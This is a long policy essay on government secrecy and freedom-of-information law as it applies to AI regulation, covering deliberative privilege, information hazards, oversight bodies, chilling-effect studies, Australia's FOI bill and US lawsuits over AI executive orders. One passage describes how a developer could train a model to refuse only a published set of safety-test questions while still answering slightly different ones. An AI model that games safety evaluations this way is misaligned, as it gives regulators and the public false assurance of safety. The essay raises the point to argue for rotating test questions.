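Defenders accept that protection should weaken once the government decides. The ICO considers a safe space most valuable early on and gives it little weight after the decision, apart from a short period in which ministers explain it. The Supreme Court agrees that the reason for the privilege does not apply to a document that states the final decision, but the privilege can still cover earlier drafts. In the 2021 case, staff at two wildlife agencies had drafted opinions in 2013 that a proposed rule on industrial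 cooling systems would endanger protected species. Their superiors shelved the drafts, and the government issued a revised rule in 2014. Seven years later the Court ruled that the privilege still covered the drafts. Protection for such drafts therefore weakens after a decision only if the law also applies a public-interest test or a harm test.

Defenders of confidentiality also concede that facts need less protection than opinions. *Output Transparency vs. Input Transparency* (Sunstein, 2016) distinguishes a government's outputs, such as regulations, cost estimates and assessments of health risks, from its inputs, meaning who said what to whom inside government. Sunstein thinks the argument for publishing outputs is often very strong. A Cato Institute commentary objects that the same data can be both output and input, since officials collect it as a finding and then use it to decide on a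 rule. An AI laboratory's test results would raise this difficulty if they appeared in a minister's brief.

In the 1970s, when the US Environmental Protection Agency was deciding whether to ban the pesticide DDT, its staff summarised the evidence from public hearings for the head of the agency. Environmental Law Reporter (1974) explains that a court let the agency withhold the summaries, although they were factual, because choosing what to include was part of the deliberation. But all the underlying evidence was already public, and the court noted that it might well have decided differently otherwise. If an agency withheld both the test results for an AI system and its summary of them, outsiders would have no evidence to check.

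The candour argument does not cover rules that an agency has adopted. In *Sears*, the Court required release of the memoranda that ended a case by telling a regional office to drop the charge, because those worked as final decisions. The NLRB still posts such memoranda on its *Advice Memos* page. By the same reasoning, officials can keep their debate over how to test AI models private, but they cannot use the need for frank discussion to hide the criteria they now apply.

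The case for confidentiality does not extend easily to lobbyists. The Department of Justice describes a 2001 ruling in which the Supreme Court refused to treat letters from Native American tribes as internal advice, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests in a contest for a government benefit. Advice from outside consultants can still be protected, but courts have disagreed about consultants who have something to gain. In one case, a judge protected papers from a company that sold security scanners to the government and hoped to sell more.

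In 2019, a British tribunal considered a case involving the Legatum Institute, a think tank that had enjoyed generous access to officials working on trade talks with the EU. The Information Commissioner's Office reports that the tribunal favoured releasing what the institute had told officials, even though the policy was still being developed, while protecting the officials' analysis of it. The same division would suit AI policy, where a developer may advise on the rules that will bind it. The public would see what the developer asked for, and officials could still tell the minister privately what they thought of it.

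## The case for secrecy on security grounds, with checks by a few

The need for candour is a weaker reason for secrecy once a government has made its decision. Security can justify secrecy for much longer, because the danger depends on what a reader could do with the document. Instructions for making a pathogen could be as harmful in twenty years as they are today. Some officials and scholars would therefore keep certain AI policy papers closed, whatever their age, if releasing them would help attackers, expose intelligence sources, reveal how a government tests models, or disclose what companies supplied in confidence. They propose review by a few people whom the government allows to read secret material, instead of publication.

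### Dangerous findings and spoiled tests

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the concern about attackers its usual name. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information may be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to power a bomb. Drawing attention to facts that are already public can also be dangerous, because an attacker has many options and a defender's list of the worst weaknesses saves him from having to search for them.

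Suppose a government laboratory finds that one AI model, which anyone can download, gives a novice reliable help in shutting down one make of water pump. Even if officials blacked out the instructions, a reader would still learn which model to download and which pumps to attack. Defenders of secrecy would therefore withhold the whole finding. But the danger would largely end when water companies replaced the pumps, so this example supports long secrecy rather than permanent secrecy.

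Bostrom thinks the best response to a hazard is often to do nothing rather than keep it secret, because ignorance has dangers of its own, and he warns that clumsy suppression can backfire. When Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's memoir, the book became a bestseller. In the water example, the companies that run the pumps need the warning most. A government could tell them privately, but if there were hundreds of them, the news would probably leak.

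A risk assessment can also reveal how the government learned something. If it reports that a foreign laboratory will finish a powerful model by June, and only five people there know the schedule, publishing it could identify an informant. In *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, Chinen (2009) accepts that this argument can be compelling, since a target who discovers a source will cut it off and leave the government less informed in future. But he finds it weaker when the method is widely known, when the target cannot easily evade it, or when the intelligence had little influence on policy. An estimate based on satellite photographs of a data centre would need less protection than one from an informant, because it is widely known that governments take such photographs.

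Companies raise a similar worry about future cooperation. A developer that shows officials an unreleased model's safeguards may refuse to do so again if the details become public. This argument is strongest where testing is voluntary. A government that can legally demand the information has less need to promise secrecy, though it may still want to protect trade secrets.

Publishing a test can also spoil it. Suppose a government uses 300 questions to check whether models will help someone plan a cyberattack, and then publishes them. A developer could train its model to refuse those 300 while the model went on answering slightly different ones. The same could happen by accident if the questions ended up in training data collected from the web. Either way, a good score would no longer show that the model was safe. Chinen quotes Dennis Thompson, Gutmann's co-author, who makes the general point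 that with some policies, "the act of evaluating defeats the policy or undermines the process".

A government could let outsiders check the test by regularly replacing the questions and publishing the old ones, as exam boards do with past papers. It would have to withhold only the questions that themselves contain dangerous knowledge.

### The mosaic argument

Officials sometimes withhold documents that are harmless on their own, on the grounds that an adversary could combine them with others. According to Pozen, this "mosaic theory" reflects a basic rule of intelligence gathering, that items of little use separately can become significant when combined.

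A government might release three papers about its AI testing laboratory over a year: a visitors' log showing that engineers from one company came in March, a purchase order showing that the laboratory was then buying materials for tests of biological knowledge, and a statistical report showing that one model failed a test that month. None of the papers would name a model, but together they would suggest that the company's newest model could help someone make a biological weapon. A hostile government might then decide that the model was worth stealing.

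In *The Mosaic Theory* (2010), Jaffer regards the theory as uncontroversial when it merely describes a fact about information, but notes that governments usually use it as an argument. This is a problem because officials can say of almost any page that an adversary may hold the missing pieces. In *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), Pozen calls the theory "essentially valid", but found that American agencies pressed it more aggressively after the attacks of 11 September 2001, making claims that nobody could disprove and that invited abuse. He wanted judges to examine such claims more closely.

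An Australian example shows how hard the claims are to check. The Attorney-General's Department's *Talking Points* (2025), written to support a bill that would ban anonymous access requests, say that foreign adversaries commonly use legitimate channels such as freedom of information to gather "seemingly innocuous" material and piece it together into intelligence. The department added that it could not give details because the information was classified. The claim is plausible, but the public could not tell how often this happens. It also could not tell whether a ban would help, since a foreign agency could find someone to file requests under a real name.

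A judge reading in private could ask officials to identify the other pieces. In the laboratory example, the officials could produce the log, the purchase order and the report, and explain the inference. An agency that can only say that other pieces might exist has a much weaker case.

### What the private readers can do

Legislators have the widest powers of the possible overseers. American law requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities. The committees can question officials in private and influence agencies' budgets. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee draws its members from both Houses of Parliament and publishes reports, from which the prime minister can remove sensitive passages. These committees mainly oversee intelligence work, so a science ministry's assessment of an AI model might never reach them. Their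 members generally cannot tell the public what they have read.

Auditors are better at checking whether a programme works. The US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, can examine a classified programme and publish its findings with the secrets removed, but agencies do not have to follow its recommendations. Britain's National Audit Office could ask whether an AI testing programme delivered value for money. By law it may not question the merits of the policy objectives, so it could not say that the government was testing for the wrong dangers.

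Inspectors general work inside American agencies and investigate waste, fraud and misconduct. They can obtain an agency's records without filing a public records request, and staff can bring complaints to them. An inspector general could find out whether officials altered a test result to please a company, but would be less likely to rule on whether a sincere estimate of risk was too low. Their independence is limited, since some department heads can block an investigation on security grounds and the president can dismiss them. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025.

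Courts can order the release of documents, which auditors and inspectors general cannot do. But a court acts only when someone sues, and it decides whether the law allows the secrecy, not whether the policy is sound. A judge could read a badly flawed risk assessment and still uphold its secrecy because officials had classified it properly.

Letting even a few more people in on a secret can change what a government does. In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know of it, they probably share similar aims and habits of secrecy. If several Justice Department lawyers learn of it, they are likely to object that it is illegal, and may take their objections to other officials. In his view, who knows matters as well as how many know. A panel that reviews AI models in secret would benefit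 from including a public health specialist alongside its intelligence officers, though an agency that chose its own panel might pick only people who already agreed with it.

### Hiding a secret's contents and hiding its existence

Citizens can challenge a secret only if they know it exists. Gutmann and Thompson, whose account Pozen develops, call a secret shallow when people know the government is withholding something, and deep when they do not. Someone who knows that a risk assessment exists can request it, ask a legislator to read it, or sue for it.

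Thompson (1999) argues in *Democratic Secrecy* that a government may legitimately keep a policy or process secret only if its decision to do so is public, so that people can debate whether the secrecy is justified. A government could publish a paper's title but withhold its text, unless the title would reveal the secret.

The distinction has different consequences for three parts of an AI testing scheme:

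- **The questions.** The government has good reason to keep the current ones secret. It can still announce that the test exists, which dangers it covers, who wrote it and whether independent specialists have reviewed it.
- **The threshold for applying the test.** A threshold decides which models the government tests. If it were an amount of computing power used in training, a developer could stop just below it. But developers need to know the threshold in order to comply, unless officials do all the measuring themselves. The government could at least say what it measures, even if it kept the exact figure secret.
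- **The rules of the scheme.** These say who decides, how long a review takes, what follows if a model fails, and whether the company can appeal. A developer cannot use them to make a dangerous model look safe, and they would rarely help an attacker.

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, drew a similar line in August 2026. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that Chilson accepted there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark used to test models, as the scheme under Executive Order 14409 does. He added, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the framework was still evolving. The second is not a security reason, and a government can publish rules and amend them later.

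The White House did not hide the framework's existence, however, so the secret was shallow. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, could file an access request for it. Public knowledge of a secret makes a challenge possible, but the government still has to give a good reason for withholding the contents. Pozen's version of the distinction is more useful here because he treats depth as a matter of degree that depends partly on how much people know. Publishing an outline of the framework would have made the secret shallower without revealing any test questions.

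### Self-interest, deference and silence

Officials who classify a paper judge their own claim that it should be secret. Bostrom, who takes information hazards seriously, points out that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He cites the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets brings insiders status and power. Condon (2014) writes in *Illegal Secrets* that officials have a strong incentive to hide unlawful conduct. An official who approved a dangerous model might sincerely believe that releasing a paper that criticised the approval would help an enemy.

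Defenders can reply that somebody has to decide what stays secret, and that an elected government has a better claim to do so than a journalist or a leaker. Mokrosinska (2018), in *Why states have no right to privacy*, argues that a democratic state's right to rule includes a right to keep secrets, and that this right does not depend on the merits of each secret. But she denies that governments have a right to *privacy*, because private matters are largely not other people's legitimate concern, while a government must account to its citizens. Her defence of secrecy still depends on overseers who can hold the government to account.

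American courts have been weak overseers of classified records. Perlin (2020), in *Defense and Deference*, studied lawsuits over the security exemption in the US Freedom of Information Act. Courts ruled for the government 76.2 per cent of the time even when its written justification was substandard, and the quality of the justification made no statistically significant difference to the result. Judges generally accept a justification that is "logical and plausible".

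Judges have reason to be cautious, because they know less about security than the officials do and cannot take back a document once it is public. A poor justification does not prove that the document was harmless, so some of those rulings may have reached the right result. Perlin objects mainly to the superficial review. She describes a case in which the *Washington Post* sought records of the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The court appointed a special master, an outside reviewer, to examine a sample from 14,000 pages. The Defense Department then reviewed the records again and released many documents, including the text of an Associated Press news report. It had not told the court that it was withholding a news story.

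A court could use the same method for AI, with a reviewer who understands model testing. Perlin also proposes that officials state the probability that release would damage national security. An official could invent a convenient figure, and nobody can check the forecast for a document that stays secret, but a judge could at least question a low figure.

A legislative committee that oversees spies may also have nobody on its staff who can tell whether a test of an AI model was rigorous, and it cannot simply send a secret report to a university for comment. *Strictly Confidential*, from CISAC, Stanford University's security research centre, warns that officials who restrict information cut themselves off from scientists and engineers who are often better at identifying threats. Defenders would answer that committees can hire specialists and that governments can clear outside scientists to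 read the papers. This would help, but the few people with the right skills often work for AI developers or hope to.

Overseers who find a problem may be unable to tell the public what it is. In 2011 Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how their government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law, but he could not describe the interpretation. The public learned what he meant two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the National Security Agency was collecting millions of Americans' phone records.

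Defenders of secrecy can point out that overseers can act without speaking publicly, for example by cutting a budget or pressing officials in private. These methods work best when most of the committee agrees, so a lone dissenter has few options. For AI, a government could agree in advance on facts that overseers may always disclose, such as how many models failed a test and how many of those it allowed onto the market anyway. Where only a few companies take part, even those numbers might identify a model, and officials could oppose releasing them with the mosaic argument, which holds that harmless details can reveal secrets when combined.

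## Does the prospect of publication make advice less frank?

American courts have mostly assumed that the prospect of publication makes advice less frank. Researchers in Britain have looked for this effect by interviewing officials, and economists have compared what US central bankers said before and after they learned that transcripts of their meetings would become public.

Robert Hazell, a professor at University College London (UCL) who led the British research, distinguishes three chilling effects: less thorough advice from officials, less frank discussion among ministers, and a poorer official record (Independent Commission on Freedom of Information, *Note of meeting between Lord Burns and Professor Hazell*, 2015). People often treat evidence of one as proof of another. For example, a minister who deletes his messages damages the record, but he may still have received frank advice.

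### What British officials and ministers reported

Hazell, Worthy and Glover (2010) evaluated the early years of the British Act in *The impact of the Freedom of Information Act on central government*. They interviewed officials, requesters and journalists, surveyed requesters and studied national media stories. Hazell later told the Independent Commission that the team had asked about the chilling effect in 100 interviews for this project, and in 20 more for a separate project on policy-making for the Information Commissioner.

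Ministers strongly believed the prospect of publication made advice less frank. Officials were more relaxed, because they knew people were unlikely to request any particular piece of advice. Hazell had found no strong evidence that the Act itself was making advice less frank. Record-keeping had got worse, but he thought this was partly because of tighter budgets and the move to electronic files. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, the UCL team also found that written records were sometimes less full and frank than the advice itself.

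The interviews could mislead in either direction. An official who has softened her advice has failed in her duty and may not admit it, while a minister may find it convenient to blame the Act for thin records. The researchers also had no comparable measure of frankness from before 2005, when the Act took effect. They could probably have detected a collapse in frankness but might have missed a modest decline.

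The House of Commons Justice Committee reviewed the Act in 2012, hearing 37 witnesses and receiving 140 written submissions (PSA Parliaments, 2018). Lord O'Donnell, who had recently retired as head of the civil service, told the committee that officials would find channels the Act did not cover. Civil Service World quotes him as predicting, "Things are not going to be written down."

The committee's conclusions appear in the Ministry of Justice's *Government Response to the Justice Committee's Report* (2012). The committee noted that the UCL team had judged the effect "negligible to marginal", but that some of the team's interviewees had attributed changes in behaviour at least partly to the Act. It added that a chilling effect would by its nature leave little hard evidence, so it gave some weight to the impressions of former ministers and officials. It could not conclude "with any certainty"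 that the Act had caused a chilling effect, and it advised against any major cut in access rights. The government accepted that the effect was hard to assess, but worried that officials who believed the Act protected them poorly might become less frank even if that belief was mistaken.

Three years later the government set up the Independent Commission under Lord Burns, with terms of reference that suggested it might restrict the Act. Worthy and Hazell, in *Disruptive or beneficial?*, report that the Commission received more than 30,000 written responses, 29,334 of them through a campaign website, but none from a central government department. The departments did not use this chance to document the harm that ministers complained of.

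According to the *Independent Freedom of Information Commission Report* (March 2016), central government received over 400,000 requests between 2005 and 2015 and used section 35, the exemption for policy-making, about 8,000 times. Requesters complained to the Information Commissioner in 213 of those cases. The Commissioner upheld the refusal in full in 58 per cent of them, upheld it in part in 9 per cent, and overturned it in 33 per cent. The Commissioner therefore rejected at least part of the refusal in about 90 cases, or roughly one in 90 section 35 refusals. Departments' results improved over the period, from losing all or part of every case in 2006 to winning 83 per cent outright in 2015.

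These figures measure the risk of forced release. They exclude papers that departments released voluntarily and do not measure how frankly officials wrote. They suggest that officials who soften their advice for fear of a release order overestimate the risk. The Commission proposed giving frank exchanges of advice some extra weight when officials apply the public-interest test, but concluded that candid risk assessments needed no additional protection.

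British evidence suggests that the Freedom of Information Act has not caused a large drop in the quality of officials' advice. Worthy and Hazell went further in 2016, calling the chilling effect a myth and saying that the Justice Committee had found the same, but the committee had left the question open.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The closest thing to a natural experiment comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates. Staff had long taped its meetings to help write the minutes, but most members believed the staff kept no word-for-word record. In autumn 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, disclosed that typed transcripts existed. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they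 said once they knew the public would read it.

In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage recorded whether each member voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposal on interest rates. Votes would have been a poor measure of disagreement. Meade had earlier estimated that between 1989 and 1997 members disagreed aloud about 30 per cent of the time but cast dissenting votes only about 7.5 per cent of the time. Members voiced disagreement less often after 1993, but the American economy grew steadily in the mid-1990s, so they may also have had less to disagree about.

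In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat tried to separate the effect of publication from that of a calm economy. They used software to sort what members said at 149 meetings between 1987 and 2006 into 40 topics, and counted how often members spoke and how much they referred to data. Then they compared newcomers with long-serving members. Newcomers still have a reputation to make, so publication should affect them more, whereas a calm economy should affect everyone.

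The researchers found two opposing effects. After 1993, newcomers covered more topics and used more data when members took turns describing the state of the economy, which suggests that they prepared more thoroughly. The researchers call this effect discipline. But newcomers also spoke up less often and kept to fewer topics when the committee discussed what to do about interest rates, an effect the researchers call conformity.

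To judge which effect mattered more, the researchers measured how much the topics a member raised came up later in colleagues' remarks. Newcomers' influence rose after 1993, so the researchers concluded that discipline probably outweighed conformity. Influence over a conversation does not show whether the committee set better interest rates.

Officials who advise on AI work under different conditions from the committee members, who knew that a transcript with their names on it would come out. The public will probably never ask for a British analyst's brief, and if someone does, the department will usually black out a junior author's name, so the prospect of publication should affect her advice less. However, an access request can succeed while the minister who received the brief is still in office, whereas the transcripts stay closed for five years. An analyst also depends more on her superiors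 for promotion than a central banker with a long fixed term does.

The discipline effect seems most likely to carry over to technical work. An analyst who expects outside specialists to read her estimate of what an AI model can do has good reason to check it first. Conformity is a greater risk in a meeting about whether to approve the model, especially if everyone knows what the minister wants. This is a reason to publish the risk assessment but keep the meeting private. Nobody has tested this on AI policy staff, and the evidence about newcomers comes from one committee with an unusually dominant chairman.

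### When watching an adviser makes her conform

Prat's *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) had already explained why openness could have both effects. It models an expert who wants to seem able and an employer who is trying to judge the expert's ability. The employer may see the expert's decision, its consequences, or both. The expert has a reason to get the decision right if the employer sees the consequences, but if the employer sees only the decision, the expert has a reason to do whatever people expect an able expert to do, even when private information points the other way. The employer then gets worse decisions and has more trouble identifying the able experts, because all the experts act alike.

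Suppose an official tests a new AI model. Everyone in her department starts out thinking that serious harm is 5 per cent likely. Her results are alarming and raise her own estimate to 30 per cent, but her colleagues have not seen them and stay at 5. Half of the officials who do this work are able and half are less able, and neither she nor her readers know which she is. Over 1,000 such reviews, the results look like this:

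| Test result and what happened | Able officials | Less able officials | Share who are able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming, and harm followed | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| Alarming, but no harm followed | 10 | 60 | 14% |
| Reassuring, but harm followed | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| Reassuring, and no harm followed | 465 | 415 | 53% |

Harm followed in 50 of the 1,000 cases, which gives the colleagues' 5 per cent. It followed in 30 of the 100 cases with an alarming result, which gives the official's 30 per cent.

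If the official warns the minister and outsiders read the warning before anyone knows what will happen, their estimate of the chance that she is able falls from 50 per cent to 30, because only 30 of every 100 warnings come from able officials. If she reports no concern, it rises to 52 per cent, because able officials account for 470 of the 900 reassuring results. An official who cares mainly about her reputation will therefore report no concern even when her result is alarming. If everyone with an alarming result does the same, a reassuring report is no longer evidence of ability, and the estimate stays at 50 per cent, which is still better for her than 30.

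The official's silence could be expensive. Suppose that serious harm would cost £100 million, and that delaying the model would prevent it at a cost of £10 million. A minister who hears the official's estimate of a 30 per cent chance of harm should delay, because the expected loss from release is £30 million. A minister who hears "5 per cent" will expect a loss of only £5 million and let the release go ahead.

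Now suppose that outsiders read her advice only after they know whether harm occurred. If she warned, their estimate of her ability rises to 67 per cent if harm follows and falls to 14 per cent if it does not, which averages 30 per cent given the odds she sees. If she reassured, the estimate is 25 per cent if harm follows and 53 per cent if it does not, which averages about 44 per cent. Warning still lowers her expected reputation, but by less than 15 percentage points instead of 22. In his general model, Prat likewise finds that seeing decisions and seeing consequences work better together.

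The penalty remains in this example even when readers know the outcome, because harm that is 30 per cent likely will usually not happen, and her warning will then look like a mistake. With these figures, she would gain from warning only if she thought harm was at least 48 per cent likely. If the department delays the model, readers may never learn whether it would have caused harm, so even late publication may not vindicate her.

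The penalty for warning comes from the assumption that less able officials raise most of the false alarms. If less able officials instead approved everything, a warning would be a sign of ability and publication would encourage it. The model also has only one audience, but a real official may conform to please her minister even when her advice stays secret.

### Advice that nobody writes down

The clearest evidence of a chilling effect is about record-keeping, mostly by politicians. Worthy (2025), in *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20*, reports no sign of the effect among British officials, who told his team that they would get into more trouble for lacking a record than for having one. He adds that departments' use of the two exemptions for advice has not jumped. This is weak evidence against a chilling effect, because advice that was never written down doesn't need an exemption.

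Politicians have sometimes said why they avoid leaving records. Vaughan Gething, later first minister of Wales, told colleagues during the Covid pandemic that he was deleting their group's messages, and noted that an access request could capture them. In Northern Ireland, an inquiry into a failed subsidy scheme for renewable heating found that people had deliberately kept no records of some meetings to frustrate access requests. These cases are more direct evidence than an interview about other people's habits, but they came to light through inquiries into particular episodes, so they don't show how common the practice is.

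Records also disappear when nobody is trying to avoid a request. In January 2024 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, sent a message about the trade talks between the EU and the South American bloc Mercosur to Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. He used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. Someone asked for the message that month. The Commission's central office passed the request to von der Leyen's staff, who left it unanswered for 15 months. In July 2025 the Commission replied that the message had existed but that it no longer had a copy. It said the message had only repeated a known French position. In its security rules, the Commission told staff to switch on automatic deletion to limit leaks.

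The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on how the European Commission dealt with a request*, issued on 3 June 2026, calls this handling maladministration. The Ombudsman could not rule out that the phone had deleted the message after the request arrived. She formally recommended that the Commission improve how it handles and monitors requests involving commissioners' private offices. In two further suggestions, which carry less weight, she said the Commission should keep any document from the moment someone requests it until all challenges are over, and should keep messages between commissioners and national leaders or ministers for a reasonable period, even on apps that delete them. She gave the Commission until 3 September 2026 to respond to the recommendation.

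The second suggestion would matter more for AI policy, because outsiders rarely learn that a message exists in time to ask for it. If a head of government texted a commissioner to ask for weaker rules on powerful AI models, a duty to keep the message only once someone had requested it would usually start too late. A general duty to keep messages would also let an investigator check the Commission's claim that a message contained nothing new.

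Chatbots create a written record of questions that a minister might once have asked an adviser in person. In March 2025 the magazine *New Scientist* used an access request to obtain the prompts that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had typed into ChatGPT in his official role. He had asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" meant. His department said he used the tool alongside officials' advice, not as a substitute for it.

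The ICO, the British regulator, later confirmed in its guidance *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that the Act covers both the prompts and the answers when staff use AI for work. If the tool stores old conversations, the public body must search them when it receives a relevant request, and it should move official material into its own records system.

Publishing a chatbot's answers cannot make it less candid, because it has no career to protect. But a minister who knows that journalists can read his prompts may hesitate to admit to the chatbot that he does not understand his department's risk assessment, though such admissions should be encouraged. He could ask an official aloud instead, or use a setting that does not save the conversation. However, if he used the chatbot's answers to overrule his experts, the log might be the only evidence of his reasons, because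 nobody in the department would have written the advice he followed.

### AI-generated requests and the Australian bill

People also use chatbots to write access requests, and in 2025 the Australian government cited this as a reason to narrow its access law. Its Freedom of Information Amendment Bill would have banned anonymous requests, allowed fees for requests that did not concern the applicant's personal information, and let agencies refuse any request likely to take more than 40 hours. It would also have extended the Cabinet exemption and listed harm to frank advice as a factor against releasing deliberative papers.

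Ministers warned of AI bots and foreign actors. On 2 September 2025, the day before the government introduced the bill, a member of the public asked for the evidence behind these warnings. The Attorney-General's Department's *Freedom of Information Request FOI25/403* (2025) records that the department identified eight documents, released three in full and three in part, and withheld two. The papers came out a month late, on 3 November, the day before the House of Representatives began debating the bill.

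The released documents contain little evidence. The Attorney-General's Department cited one unnamed agency, which had found AI-generated content in almost 20 per cent of its personal cases and 50 per cent of its non-personal ones. The released pages do not give the number of cases or how the agency detected the AI content. These figures would include people who asked a chatbot to tidy up a letter, so they are not evidence of bots acting alone. The documents give no figure for requests from foreign actors, a subject on which the department relied on classified advice. Two of the three documents released in full were American press articles about AI and records requests, and the third was the minister's speech introducing the bill.

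The department also cited a Washington state law that lets agencies refuse requests from bots. It said the law resulted from a flood of AI-generated requests to election workers during the 2020 presidential election, but Washington passed it in 2017.

The two refused documents, dated July 2025, were a Cabinet paper and a ministerial briefing on Cabinet business. They may contain better evidence, but the Cabinet exemption has no public-interest test. The government was asking Parliament to extend this exemption while using it to withhold part of the case for the bill.

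The Parliament of Australia's *Key issues* sets out the findings of a Senate committee that examined the bill. Officials told the committee that some requests written with AI were long and hard to understand, and took several exchanges to clarify. They also said that no law requires agencies to record which requests come from AI or from foreign actors, so the government had no count. The best evidence of deliberate flooding came from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, where requests rose by 2,288 per cent in one year. Most came through one website, as part of a campaign to tie up the regulator's staff. This shows that mass requests can be a serious burden, but it is little evidence of a problem with AI or foreign governments. A ban on anonymity would also not stop campaigners who were willing to give their names.

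Agencies have less drastic ways to deal with such requests. Australian guidance already suggests online forms that can detect a bot, though agencies must accept requests made in other ways. The British regulator told public bodies that existing rules are generally adequate, because they let a body ask a requester to clarify a confusing request, refuse one that would cost too much, and reject a campaign meant only to disrupt its work.

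For the clause on frank advice, the government relied instead on a 2015 review by Peter Shergold, a former head of the Australian public service. Shergold called the access law "a significant barrier to frank written advice". The Australian Public Service Commission agreed, telling the committee that requests about unfinished work discouraged officials from sharing views with colleagues in writing. Both drew on experience of government, but neither offered a measurement comparable to those in the Federal Reserve studies. When critics pointed out that public servants already have a duty to be frank, the department replied that this duty does not make all advice suitable for publication.

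The AI argument and the candour argument support different parts of the bill. A wider Cabinet exemption would not address requests made by bots, and it would withhold papers from named journalists too. Someone asking for the analysis behind an AI policy would also have faced the fee and the 40-hour limit. People seeking their own files, who make up most applicants, would not have had to pay the fee.

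The committee recommended that the Senate pass the bill. Senator Fatima Payman, an independent who opposed it, counted only two supportive submissions out of 70, both from government bodies. Payman (2026) writes in *Liberals and Nationals give Govt free kick on blocking transparency* that her motion to drop the bill failed because most opposition senators abstained. Some other submissions backed parts of the bill. The main public sector union, for instance, supported identity checks on requests for personal information.

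The House of Representatives passed the bill on 6 November 2025, but the government withdrew it from the Senate on 5 March 2026. The Parliament of Australia's *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025* (2025) page now lists it as "Not Proceeding". In the Senate record on OpenAustralia (2026), Senator Katy Gallagher, speaking for the government, conceded that the bill lacked the support to pass but said the government was still committed to reform.

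## The United States: when does a policy document stop being advice?

The US Freedom of Information Act's exemption for advice has no public-interest test, so a requester cannot defeat it by showing that a document matters to voters. Disputes are usually about whether the document is still advice. Two lawsuits, seven years apart, have applied the Act to national AI policy. One concerned a commission that only made recommendations. The other concerns rules that officials finished in the summer of 2026, showed to selected companies and refused to publish.

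### An advisory commission opens its files

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to recommend how the United States should develop AI for defence and security. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and the other members included senior figures from Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington privacy group, the commission held dozens of meetings and received more than 100 briefings in its first year, all closed to the public.

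EPIC asked the Defense Department for the commission's papers in February 2019, asked the commission itself in September, and sued both later that month. Judge Trevor McFadden declined to order a quick release, but on 3 December he ruled that the commission was an "agency", the only kind of body the Act covers. Congress had described it in law as "an independent establishment" within the executive branch. The commission now had to justify whatever it withheld, though the ruling did not order the release of any particular paper.

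In June 2020 Judge McFadden ruled that the commission also had to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires advisory committees to announce their meetings, admit the public and release their papers as they work. The commission argued that it could not be subject to both laws. He called the obligations "complementary, not conflicting", since one law required the commission to answer requests for past records and the other required it to open its future work to the public.

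The commission released 105 pages in January 2020 and had made 14 releases by the end of February 2021. The files included a draft of its preliminary report, the conclusions of its working groups and members' emails. One internal report called the consequences of China's use of AI "draconian", yet described mass surveillance as "a killer application" for AI. The commission also released an email exchange about a footnote attacking the EU's data protection law, with the correspondents' names blacked out.

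An agency could have claimed the advice exemption for much of this material, and nearly all of it came out before the commission approved its final report on 1 March 2021. EPIC therefore had time to read the papers, follow the commission's reasoning and respond. It urged binding limits on the use of AI, but the commission instead recommended risk assessments, an independent auditor and a task force to consider legal restrictions.

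The main defendant in the 2026 case is the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cybersecurity policy from within the Executive Office of the President. ONCD was already handling access requests. America First Legal (2026), a conservative group, had sued it in February for records of the Biden administration's work on misinformation, and in March 2026 ONCD had proposed its own procedures in *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act*.

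### An order, a framework and a clearinghouse

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security, on 2 June 2026. He had postponed an earlier draft weeks before, as Burg and Worcester reported in *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (2026). According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, officials had considered a 90-day government review before settling on up to 30 days. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models.

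Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) sets out the provisions that matter for the lawsuit. Section 3(a) directed agencies to create "a classified benchmarking process" for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", a term the order does not define. Section 3(b) directed them to create a "voluntary framework with AI developers". A participating developer would ask the government whether its model was covered. If it was, the developer would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access, and "trusted partners" could then use the model before its general release. Agencies had 60 days for both tasks. The order required the benchmarking process to be classified but included no such requirement for the framework.

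Events in June made the framework look less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, sent the AI developer Anthropic a directive. Within 90 minutes the company had suspended access worldwide to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The bureau had never before used its export powers to control access to an AI model. It first let only unnamed trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted all the controls on 30 June. In the same month OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit its new models to partners that officials had vetted. On 2 July Stan reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026) that the government was negotiating standards with the developers, who by then knew that it could restrict access to models without their consent.

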